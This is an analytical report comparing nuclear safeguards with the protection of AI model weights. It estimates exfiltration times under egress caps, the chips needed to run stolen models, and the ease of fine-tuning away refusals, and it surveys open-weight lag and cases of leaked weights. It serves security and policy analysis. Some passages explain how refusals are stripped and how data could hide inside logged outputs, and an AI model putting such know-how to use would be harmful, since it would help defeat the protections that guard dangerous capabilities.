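She considers the idea of this list sound but rates its feasibility as low for now, because it would need a central body with the power to demand it. She gives her highest rating to a public database of news, company announcements, scientific papers and chip shipments, modelled on one that IAEA analysts use, and a middle rating to voluntary reporting by developers. Neither depends on counting anything. IAEA analysts compare such information with what states declare and what inspectors find, and Krawec recommends that AI verification combine its sources in the same way. The first sign of an undeclared copy might then be an unexplained chip purchase or a tip from a former employee, even if every declared inventory was in order.

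## Experiments and measurements: the time from taken weights to a working system

The IAEA's conversion times run from when a state has the material to when it has finished metal parts. For an AI model, the equivalent period runs from when someone has the weights to when they have a system that does what they want. They first have to move the file, and then may have to find chips, get the model to run, remove its refusals and train it for a particular task. The IAEA leaves transport time out of its estimates, but this section includes it because security staff can deliberately slow the transfer.

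Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. They are imperfect stand-ins for stolen models because their developers usually publish instructions and working software with the weights.

### Moving the file

A model with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up about one terabyte, half as much as the 16-bit version in the earlier examples. The table shows how long it would take to copy the file out of a data centre at different speeds, both at this size and if the thief could compress it to 2 bits per weight and repair the damage later (own arithmetic).

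| Outgoing speed | Full file (1 terabyte) | Compressed file (250 gigabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 29 days |

At the top speed, the theft finishes before anyone has read the alert. At one megabyte per second, the thief has to stay inside the network undetected for more than a week. In the IAEA's terms, a limit on outgoing data turns an abrupt taking into a protracted one. A small fraction of the file is useless by itself, so a defender who cuts the connection on the third day has probably prevented the theft.

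At least one large developer has such limits. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned more than 100 security controls and singled out one as unusual, a cap on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. The company's fuller ASL-3 report calls the cap preliminary and experimental. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until an intruder who had already broken through most other defences would still find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. Imposing the cap also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

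Anthropic's weights are probably larger than the one-terabyte example, since its February 2026 risk report refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". Three terabytes would take about 35 days to transfer at one megabyte per second (own arithmetic). Anthropic says in the same report that its protections are not meant to stop government hackers with advanced methods, and that defending against them would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

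*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to withstand those government hackers, in operations comparable to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in an isolated part of the network and use hardware rather than software to limit how much data can leave, so that the limit holds even if nobody detects the intruder. Each organisation would set its own limit according to the size of its model. Anything too large for the connection would travel on encrypted drives.

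The standard assumes that a model's weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave. This assumption is safe for a company using a model mainly for its own research, the main case Thiergart and colleagues consider, but less safe for a company with many customers. Models produce text in fragments called tokens, and at roughly four bytes per token, one megabyte per second allows only 250,000 tokens per second across all users (own arithmetic). Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the traffic by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer, or by sending only summaries of results.

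*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes compressing the text. Ordinary language compresses very well and weights generally do not, so compression shrinks legitimate traffic far more than it shrinks stolen weights. If text shrank to a tenth of its size, the operator could serve the same customers at 100 kilobytes per second, and copying out the full file would take 116 days instead of 11.6 (own arithmetic). The paper also sketches a stricter arrangement in which a weaker model writes the full replies to users and the most capable model only answers short questions from the weaker one.

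A cap would also restore some of the bookkeeping that copying defeats. The operator can compare the data that left the building with a log of the outputs it meant to send, and investigate any excess. Suppose a site sends out one megabyte per second all day, or 86.4 gigabytes, and the log matches to within 1 percent, the upper end of the mismatch Cochran gives for reprocessing plants. A thief who stayed within that margin could take 0.86 gigabytes a day. At that rate, the full file would take more than three years and the compressed one about nine and a half months (own arithmetic). Computers can count bytes much more precisely than a plant can measure plutonium, so the real margin should be smaller. Data hidden inside legitimate outputs would be harder to detect, because it would appear in the log as an ordinary answer.

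These measures work against thieves but do very little against diversion by a government that controls the data centre. Such a government can raise the cap, or copy the weights to a drive and carry it out. Filling the drive takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second (own arithmetic). Inspectors could seal the limiting hardware, as the IAEA does with containers, but they would also have to watch the doors. The government could also misuse the model where it is, without taking anything out of the building.

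Complete isolation from outside networks would be stricter still, and Anthropic's view of whether it is practical has shifted. According to the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by May 2026 early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototypes to measure how much productivity its staff would lose, and that it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done less work on the physical security those environments would need.

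### Chips and a running model

Anyone who takes a model needs enough chip memory to hold it. The table gives rough figures for three open-weight models from 2025, in the compact formats their developers released. The last column shows the fewest H100s whose combined memory could hold the weights (this report's calculation).

| Model and developer | Number of weights | Size of the file | H100s needed |
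| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117 billion | About 60 gigabytes | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, China) | 671 billion | About 670 gigabytes | 9 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, China) | 1 trillion | About 1 terabyte | 13 |

A user needs spare memory for the text the model is working on, and chips usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum for either of the larger models would be 16 H100s in two servers. A three-terabyte model would need at least 38 H100s, and therefore five servers.

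Many universities and medium-sized companies have that much equipment. At $2 per chip-hour, renting sixteen chips costs about $770 a day (own arithmetic). A buyer with a front company and a credit card could probably rent them within days, whereas buying and installing servers would more likely take months, especially for someone who had to get around export controls. These estimates are for a single working set, and someone who wanted to run thousands of instances would need longer to get the chips.

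An experienced team that already has the chips can get a published model running very quickly. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Microsoft was offering it to its cloud customers nine days later. Those nine days probably included testing and commercial decisions that a thief would skip, so they are best treated as an upper limit. Kimi K2 came out on 11 July 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI researchers published in early August, includes tests of Kimi K2 on biology questions, though the researchers may have used a copy hosted by another company.

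A stolen model could take longer to get working. The developer of a closed model may have written custom software to run it, perhaps for chips the thief does not have, and the weights do not come with an explanation of how the layers fit together. A thief who also took the code would avoid most of this delay, so Thiergart and colleagues want companies to protect their research and software as well as their weights.

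Encryption could make a much bigger difference. Under the draft SL5 standard, weights would reach each chip encrypted, and only the chip would decrypt them. A thief who copied the file on its way there would have a terabyte of unreadable data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the chips on sale do not yet fully support this. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for example, relies on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

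The form in which someone takes a model affects how soon they can use it, as it does for plutonium. Reprocessing irradiated fuel delays a state by weeks or months, whereas proper encryption hardly delays someone who has the key and probably stops anyone who doesn't, however much work they put in. If an agreement based its deadlines on the form of the weights, the deadlines would in effect depend on who could get the keys, and in a diversion the holder already has them.

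### Removing refusals and adding skills

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove most of this behaviour with further training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the cost and effort as minimal, and cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's protections while adapting it for a harmless purpose. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the released weights to restore the protections.

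Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues wanted to find out the worst that a skilled attacker could do with its weights, so they played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training system. They assumed an adversary who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical experts, specialist data and millions of dollars for chip time. That budget describes the assumed attacker, not what the experiment cost. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, or about three weeks on 1,000 chips (own arithmetic).

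The researchers first trained the model further to remove its refusals. It then refused close to 0 percent of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests of ability. Next, they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

This proved harder. The retrained model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on three of OpenAI's own four tests and one point above it on the fourth. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. Taking the most common answer from many runs did not help either.

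OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and found that the retrained model had not reached the "High" level of risk in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. For biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The study is good evidence that removing refusals is much easier than adding abilities. It is weaker evidence that taken weights are safe, because gpt-oss was not one of the most capable models even in 2025. Anthropic's roadmap describes the company's most powerful models of February 2026 as already able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Someone who took one of those models would only need to remove its refusals.

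Whoever takes the weights might not have to remove the model's refusals, because some developers already have versions that refuse less or not at all. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a "helpful-only" version of o3, which OpenAI had for testing and which does not refuse. Anthropic's risk report lists a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals, and a separate line, Claude Gov, that refuses fewer requests related to national security. Claude Gov runs on American government networks, where users need security clearances and where Anthropic said it did not monitor their use. A thief could look for versions like these instead of the public one, and a government might already have one lawfully. In either case, this stage would take no time.

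Developers could make this stage longer by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering the original training data can build tamper-resistant protections into open-weight models. If this works, an attacker has to collect specialist data and train the model on it, rather than just unlock knowledge the model already has.

Wallace and colleagues got a less encouraging result for a milder approach. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI had filtered out harmful biological material and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. The researchers trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, whose developers had not made those cuts, to stop refusing requests. The two models then did about equally well on biology. The comparison is weak evidence about what thorough filtering could achieve, because halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject.

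Filtering has two other limits. OpenAI had earlier found that access to a web browser substantially improves models' results on tests of biological risk, so an attacker may be able to use a browser to give a filtered model some of the knowledge it lacks. And a company that wants its best model to do biological research has a strong reason to leave that knowledge in.

DeepSeek's figures for R1 show most clearly what it costs to add a broad new skill to a model. DeepSeek made R1, which works through problems step by step before answering, by further training an existing model, V3. In its 2024 technical report on V3, the company put that model's training at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, or about $5.6 million at $2 per hour. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, it put the additional training for R1 at about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000.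 The additional training therefore took about 5 percent as much computation as training V3 (own arithmetic).

The main training runs for R1 were also quick, using 512 chips for about 198 hours and then for about 80 hours, or about eleven and a half days in total. None of these figures include salaries, the price of the chips or, for V3, earlier research and trial runs. Someone starting from a stolen V3 in 2024, when the method was new, would have needed more than eleven and a half days to repeat the work. After DeepSeek published the method, they would probably have needed less time than the original team.

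Perplexity, an American search company, then retrained R1 to answer questions that the Chinese original evaded. It released its version on 18 February 2025, 29 days after R1 came out. Those 29 days include the time Perplexity took to decide on the project, collect data and test the result. Wallace and colleagues cite the model as one of many "uncensored" versions of open models. The refusals concerned politics rather than weapons, but the case gives real start and end dates, which a laboratory study usually does not.

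### The comparison with enrichment

Nuclear specialists have long known that a state can save most of the work by starting with partly finished material. They measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express the effort needed to separate a given amount of uranium into a richer part and a poorer part, the waste known as tails. Cochran calculates what a state would need to produce one SQ of high enriched uranium from different starting materials.

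| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in the tails | Uranium needed | Work needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium (0.711 percent) | 0.25 percent | 5.06 tonnes | 5,422 SWU |
| Reactor fuel (4 percent) | 0.25 percent | 0.62 tonnes | 1,769 SWU |
| Reactor fuel (4 percent) | 2 percent | 1.14 tonnes | 894 SWU |

Starting from reactor fuel instead of natural uranium saves 67 percent of the enrichment work if the tails are the same. If the state uses nearly twice as much fuel and discards tails with half the fuel's uranium-235 concentration, it saves 84 percent. A hidden plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would need about 13 months to produce one SQ from natural uranium, but about 65 days from reactor fuel using this more wasteful method (own arithmetic).

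Taken weights save even more work in the same way. By DeepSeek's figures, someone who started from V3 could skip about 95 percent of the computation that went into V3 and R1 together, and someone who took R1 could skip practically all of it. In both fields, the long, conspicuous work has already happened at a declared site for a legitimate reason, so the work a cheat has to do in secret is short and fits in a small facility.

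Enrichment uses up its starting material. A state that spoils a tonne of diverted fuel has to divert another tonne, and may get caught doing so. Someone who spoils a model in training can delete the result and start again from the original file. They also need to succeed only once, because they can copy the improved model as easily as the original. A second bomb would take another 894 SWU and another tonne of fuel.

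The result of enrichment is easier to predict than the result of further training. An engineer who knows the feed, the tails and the capacity of the plant can calculate the day on which the state will have 25 kg, but nobody can calculate when a model will gain a dangerous ability. OpenAI's researchers made a serious effort to train gpt-oss to the level they were testing for and did not reach it, and they could not have predicted this from the number of chip-hours. Inspectors could therefore estimate how long a given amount of further training takes, but not what the model will be able to do afterwards.

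### A conversion-time table for weights

The IAEA's conversion times are short because it assumes that everything else is ready, including the plants, and that rehearsals with dummy components are done. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic in the nuclear case. Cochran cites a 1996 Sandia Laboratories study that estimated six technicians would need about eight months of preparation before a small reprocessing plant produced its first kilograms of plutonium. A secret plant of that kind is also hard to explain if someone finds it.

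The assumption is nearly true of a state with its own AI industry. Such a state already has data centres with ordinary uses, and its engineers can rehearse every step on an open-weight model such as Kimi K2, which serves the same purpose as the dummy components. Neither the chips nor the rehearsal would look suspicious. If the state diverts a model that one of its own companies is already running, the software is also in place.

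The assumption that everything else is ready is much less reasonable for a criminal group that has a model file and little else. It can also mislead when the intended use needs more than a computer. Someone with a model that gives excellent advice on growing a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and assuming that all of these are ready would mean assuming a hidden weapons programme. A cyberattack may need hardly any other preparation. An AI agreement would therefore do better to base its assumptions on who holds the model and which harm is at issue, unlike the IAEA's older rules, which made the same assumption about every state.

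The table below leaves out the time needed to move the material, as the IAEA does. It covers a trillion-weight model at a small scale, enough for one or a few working sets, and assumes the holder has the unencrypted weights. The estimates are judgements made for this table, except where they follow from the calculations above.

| Starting point | Getting the model to run | Changing or finishing it | Total |
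| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished model, chips and software ready | Minutes to hours (estimated) | No time for a version without refusals (estimated); otherwise up to 29 days (measured, DeepSeek-R1) | Hours to four weeks (estimated) |
| Finished model, no chips | Days to rent chips or one to six months to buy them (estimated); then up to 9 days to set up the model (measured, DeepSeek-R1) | Same as above | About a week to seven months (estimated) |
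| Unfinished checkpoint, chips ready | Minutes to hours (estimated) | 12 days of computing on 512 chips (measured, DeepSeek-R1); weeks to months for data and trial runs (estimated) | One to six months (estimated) |

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a developer saves partway through training. The last row applies to a checkpoint that has finished the long first stage of training and lacks only the later stages, as V3 did when DeepSeek began work on R1. Finishing the training of a checkpoint from halfway through the first stage would require a large cluster and could take almost as long as training a new model.

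The measured entries all come from a single model, and they show how long capable companies took when they were not racing to avoid detection. A determined state could probably work faster. The estimates for obtaining chips are the least certain, because they depend on the buyer and on how well sellers check their customers.

The first row matters most for diversion, and its lower end is far below the 7 to 10 days that the IAEA allows for plutonium metal. Cochran thought even 7 to 10 days was too short for diplomats to respond, and concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold an SQ of such material. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would forbid a state to keep covered weights in the same building as the chips to run them, which would also prevent it from using the model for legitimate purposes.

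## Trend data: how quickly a taken model loses its lead

Plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon makers want, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A store of 8 kg loses a little over 2 grams in a decade (own arithmetic), so the IAEA never has to ask whether missing plutonium is still worth having. An AI model's weights do not decay, but they can lose part of their value within months because other developers release models that are just as good.

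### Two kinds of value

A model has relative value if it is better than what others can use. This value matters to a government that wants its laboratories to work faster than a rival's, or to a company that wants to undercut its competitors. Relative value shrinks as the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) advances and other people's models improve.

Absolute capability is what a model can do, regardless of what other people have. A model that can find a flaw in a web browser and write a working exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) can still do so after better models come out.

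Defences may improve in the meantime. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, reports that those defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Someone who stole the model today could not exploit those flaws on patched machines, but could use it to look for new ones. Help with a biological weapon probably keeps its value longer, because developing a vaccine takes far longer than patching software.

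A thief gains a smaller advantage over rivals than a government that diverts a model. The company that trained a stolen model still has it, so the thief only catches up with that company while gaining a lead over everyone else. A government that diverts the world's best model from a company on its own territory starts with a lead over every other country.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

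A taken model loses its lead once an open-weight model is as good, because anyone can then download an equivalent. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is therefore a reasonable first estimate of how long a lead lasts.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the average lag using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they identified the best open-weight model available and the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The four-month figure is the average time between that date and the day in question.

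The result depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. They used a generous rule, counting an open-weight model as level with the closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must instead have the higher best-estimate score, the lag grows to six months.

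The average gap of 8 points (with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11) also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year, so 8 points is between six and seven months of progress (own arithmetic).

The true lag may be even longer. Edwards and Emberson point out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that the leading companies do not always release their best models. Unreleased models matter here because a spy or a government could take one.

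Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. Özcan and colleagues cite an older Epoch figure, from 2024, of 5 to 22 months depending on the task. These numbers do not establish a trend, because the measurements changed. The index itself also changed between editions. The earlier page compares its 7 points to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but the newer table puts those two models less than 3 points apart. A treaty that set a limit in index points would therefore have to name the edition.

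A general index may also hide differences in the abilities most relevant to an agreement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested offensive cyber skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4-Pro.

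AISI also tested the models on simulated networks. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier even at release, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months.

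AISI regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It found lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills seems to have narrowed. But it warns against applying its results to other abilities, and says they do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

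Several others have measured the lag in different ways. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also assessed GLM-5.2. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied a cyber version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3, the next model in the series. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a result for a test of reasoning about photographs of flat-pack furniture. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the company Artificial Analysis to count the days between each open-weight release and the first closed model with at least the same score.

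| Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 months | CAISI |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days | Raschka |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 4 months | CAISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Furniture assembly | Best available | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

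The estimates differ partly because they measure the lag on different days. Raschka counts to the day the open-weight model comes out, which gives 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first downloadable model to match Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December, no better open-weight model had come out, and the lag had grown to 93 days. A daily average like Epoch's includes these waiting periods, so it is higher than a count made only on release days. The release-day count is more relevant to someone holding a taken model, because the lead ends on that day.

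The lag also depends on the task. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on one test of financial research, so there was no lag on that test.

Exploit writing is the clearest example of how quickly a single ability can spread. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series. The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In Anthropic's results on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3, released in August, built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference of six attempts could easily be due to chance.

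So on this test, a downloadable model had reached the level of Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it. Barry's broader cyber index gives a longer lag of six to seven months. On that index, GLM-5.3 had caught up by August 2026 only with models from January or February, which are older than Mythos Preview. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open release is dangerous. But even on the slower estimate, the most worrying cyber abilities at any given time are available to everyone about seven months later.

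### Why a fixed ability keeps getting cheaper

Open-weight developers catch up even though they usually have fewer chips, because reaching a given level of ability takes less computation every year. Developers find better model designs, choose cleaner data, and learn which kinds of further training work. Later developers can also use published research and train on the outputs of stronger models (distillation).

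Researchers disagree widely about how quickly the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it falls about threefold a year. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted ordinary text, so their figure is of little use for judging recent methods of further training. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues published a new estimate of about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. In the same month the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development, estimated 16 to 60 times a year for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the computation followers need to match an ability leaders already have.

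These estimates have very different implications for an inspector. The large training run in the earlier example used 10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could perform in 29 days. The table shows how many H100s would be enough to train an equally capable model in 29 days at later dates (own arithmetic).

| Yearly fall in computation | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 |
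| 6 times | 17,000 | 2,800 |
| 16 times | 6,300 | 390 |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 |

With 11,000 chips, the run still needs a data centre that satellites and electricity records could reveal. With 28, it fits in four servers.

Epoch AI's table of scores shows why a better estimate is hard to make. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 after about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024 with 3.3 × 10^24, less than a sixth as much. On those figures, the computation needed to match GPT-4 fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year, since V3 also scored higher. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the updated DeepSeek-R1, from three months later, both scored 142, and R1 used about an eighth of the computation. At that pace the computation needed would fall several thousandfold in a year (own arithmetic), which is absurd. The two companies had different habits and budgets,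 and any estimate based on comparisons like these has the same problem.

I think a negotiator could defend a figure between three and ten times for training from scratch, though my judgement would not belong in a treaty text. The fall is likely to be faster for developers who can learn from a stronger model.

Running a model gets cheaper as well. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and calculated $0.28 for V4-Pro at its developer's list price, about 45 times less for a model released five months later. A company can sell at a loss or at a large profit, but pricing alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card match the frontier's performance within about a year. At that point, inspectors can no longer learn much from a chip count about who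 can use the ability on a small scale.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that everyone gets more ability from the computation they already have. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold each year, someone with 2,800 chips can in two years reach the level that takes 100,000 chips today. By then, a company that still has 100,000 chips can do the equivalent of a run 36 times larger than today's (own arithmetic).

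The largest developers therefore tend to reach new abilities, including dangerous ones, before smaller developers do. This gives governments some time to test an ability and prepare before it spreads. It also explains how relative value can last for the leaders as a group even as any particular model loses its lead.

### A lead of five points

Suppose someone takes a model that scores 5 index points more than the best downloadable one, and that downloadable models gain 15 points a year. If the holder leaves the model as it is, the lead lasts

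5 ÷ 15 = one third of a year, or four months.

In practice, a lead shrinks in steps, because the top open-weight score rises only when somebody releases a better model. At the start of 2026, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's table was DeepSeek-V3.2, at 146.5, so a model with a 5-point lead would have scored 151.5. Kimi K2.5 cut that lead to about 3 points on 27 January, and Kimi K2.6 ended it on 20 April with a score of 151.6, after 109 days (own arithmetic). However, the uncertainty interval for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so nobody could have been sure on the day of its release that the lead had gone.

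Four months is shorter than some of the conversion times estimated earlier. A thief who has to buy chips may need up to seven months to get a working system, and by then could have downloaded an equally good model for free. Plutonium, by contrast, does not become less useful to a state that takes seven months to convert it.

A capable holder would improve the model, and GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can gain from further training. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, which was released in June. Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to further training. Kumari reports that on Anthropic's test of taking control of programs, GLM-5.2 solved none of 100 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved four. Z.ai had its own staff, data and methods, and may have started well before June, so a thief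 would probably need more than the two months between the releases to make a similar improvement.

The next table starts from the same 5-point lead and varies what the holder does with the model (own arithmetic).

| Holder's improvements | How long the lead lasts |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4 months |
| 5 points a year | 6 months |
| A single gain of 5 points at the start | 8 months |
| 10 points a year | 12 months |
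| 15 points a year or more | Indefinitely |

The last row describes a holder who is already as good at improving models as the open-weight developers. Few thieves would be that good, but a government working with a leading company might be.

The holder could also use the taken model for AI research and build a better model of its own before the temporary lead runs out. For example, a state's own models might keep level with the downloadable ones by gaining 15 points a year. If the taken model speeds up the state's research by a fifth for four months, its own models will be 1 point ahead, which is worth about 24 days. If research goes twice as fast, they will be 5 points ahead, as large a lead as the one it took (own arithmetic). The result depends almost entirely on the assumed speed-up. The calculation also leaves out limits on the chips needed for experiments, which might slow the research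 however good the model's ideas are.

### How a threshold would have to move

An agreement that aims to stop states from gaining an advantage would have to raise its threshold as the frontier advances. Suppose it covered every model at least 5 points above the best downloadable one. In late April 2026 that was Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, so the threshold would have been 156.6 and the agreement would have covered GPT-5.5, at 158.2. If the threshold rose by 15 points a year, it would have passed GPT-5.5 in less than six weeks (own arithmetic), leaving inspectors hardly any time to agree on a first visit.

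An agreement to limit absolute danger needs a threshold that doesn't change as models improve. If states decide that no unsupervised model should be able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, the arrival of better models does not make that ability any safer. States might relax the threshold if vaccines and screening improved enough.

If the same agreement sets its threshold as an amount of training computation, the threshold has to fall over time to keep covering the same ability. An ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years if the requirement fell threefold each year, and about 2.8 × 10^22 if it fell sixtyfold (own arithmetic). A limit at the lower figure would cover the ordinary work of many companies and university departments. FLOP limits in draft treaties therefore need a revision procedure, and every party could cite whichever of the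 conflicting estimates supports the revision it prefers.

Both kinds of threshold lose their purpose once anyone can download a model with the ability in question. Inspectors could still detect that a state had diverted a closed model that writes exploits as well as GLM-5.3, but the state could have had the same skill by downloading GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai cannot recall. The threshold would have to lapse for exploit-writing and stay in force for other abilities, since the closed model may also have biology skills that no downloadable model has. Limits on chips would still have some value against harms that require running thousands of instances.

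Unlike plutonium's half-life, the open-weight lag depends on what companies choose to release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish safety tests, and it could have held them back for a year. If states agreed to keep models with certain abilities closed, those abilities would stay scarce and a fixed threshold would be worth enforcing for longer. The threshold would still become less useful as the cost of training fell, because each year more developers could reach the same abilities by themselves, including some in countries that had not signed the agreement.

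## Case reports: how long copying went unnoticed

If a copied model keeps its lead for only a few months, noticing the copy weeks late uses up much of the time to respond. The table lists the main public cases. Only three involve model weights, so it also includes thefts of trade secrets and the mass collection of a model's answers. Dates marked "inferred" are limits worked out from other dates. The rest come from the companies, prosecutors or press reports.

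| Material copied | Copying began | Holder noticed | Public learned | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of LLaMA, a Meta research model | 24 February to 3 March 2023 (inferred) | About 3 March 2023 (inferred) | 3 March 2023 | No |
| Weights of a Mistral model, known as Miqu | After September 2023 (inferred) | By 31 January 2024 (inferred) | Late January 2024 | No |
| Google's AI chip secrets | 21 May 2022 | On or just after 29 December 2023 | 6 March 2024 | FBI seized copies |
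| OpenAI's internal discussions | Early 2023 | By April 2023 (inferred) | July 2024 | None reported |
| Unfinished models of Fireworks AI's customers | By 24 October 2026 (inferred) | By 9 November 2026 (inferred) | 9 November 2026 | None reported |
| Claude's answers, by MiniMax | Not published | While the copying was under way | 23 February 2026 | No |
| Claude's answers, by Alibaba-affiliated operators | 22 April 2026 | By 10 June 2026 (inferred) | 24 June 2026 | No |

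Only in the Google case are both the start of the copying and its discovery documented, and they were at least 587 days apart. If the start date in the Alibaba case is right, Anthropic noticed the copying within 49 days (own arithmetic).

### Leaked and stolen weights

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. A week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not remove the ones people had already saved.

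A model called Miqu appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on about 28 January 2024. Three days later Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. He said the leaked copy had a watermark. Mistral had finished training the model around the end of September 2023, so the employee could have held the file for up to four months before it appeared online.

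Both developers found out quickly only because the leakers published the files. A private copy of Miqu would probably have gone unnoticed, with or without a watermark.

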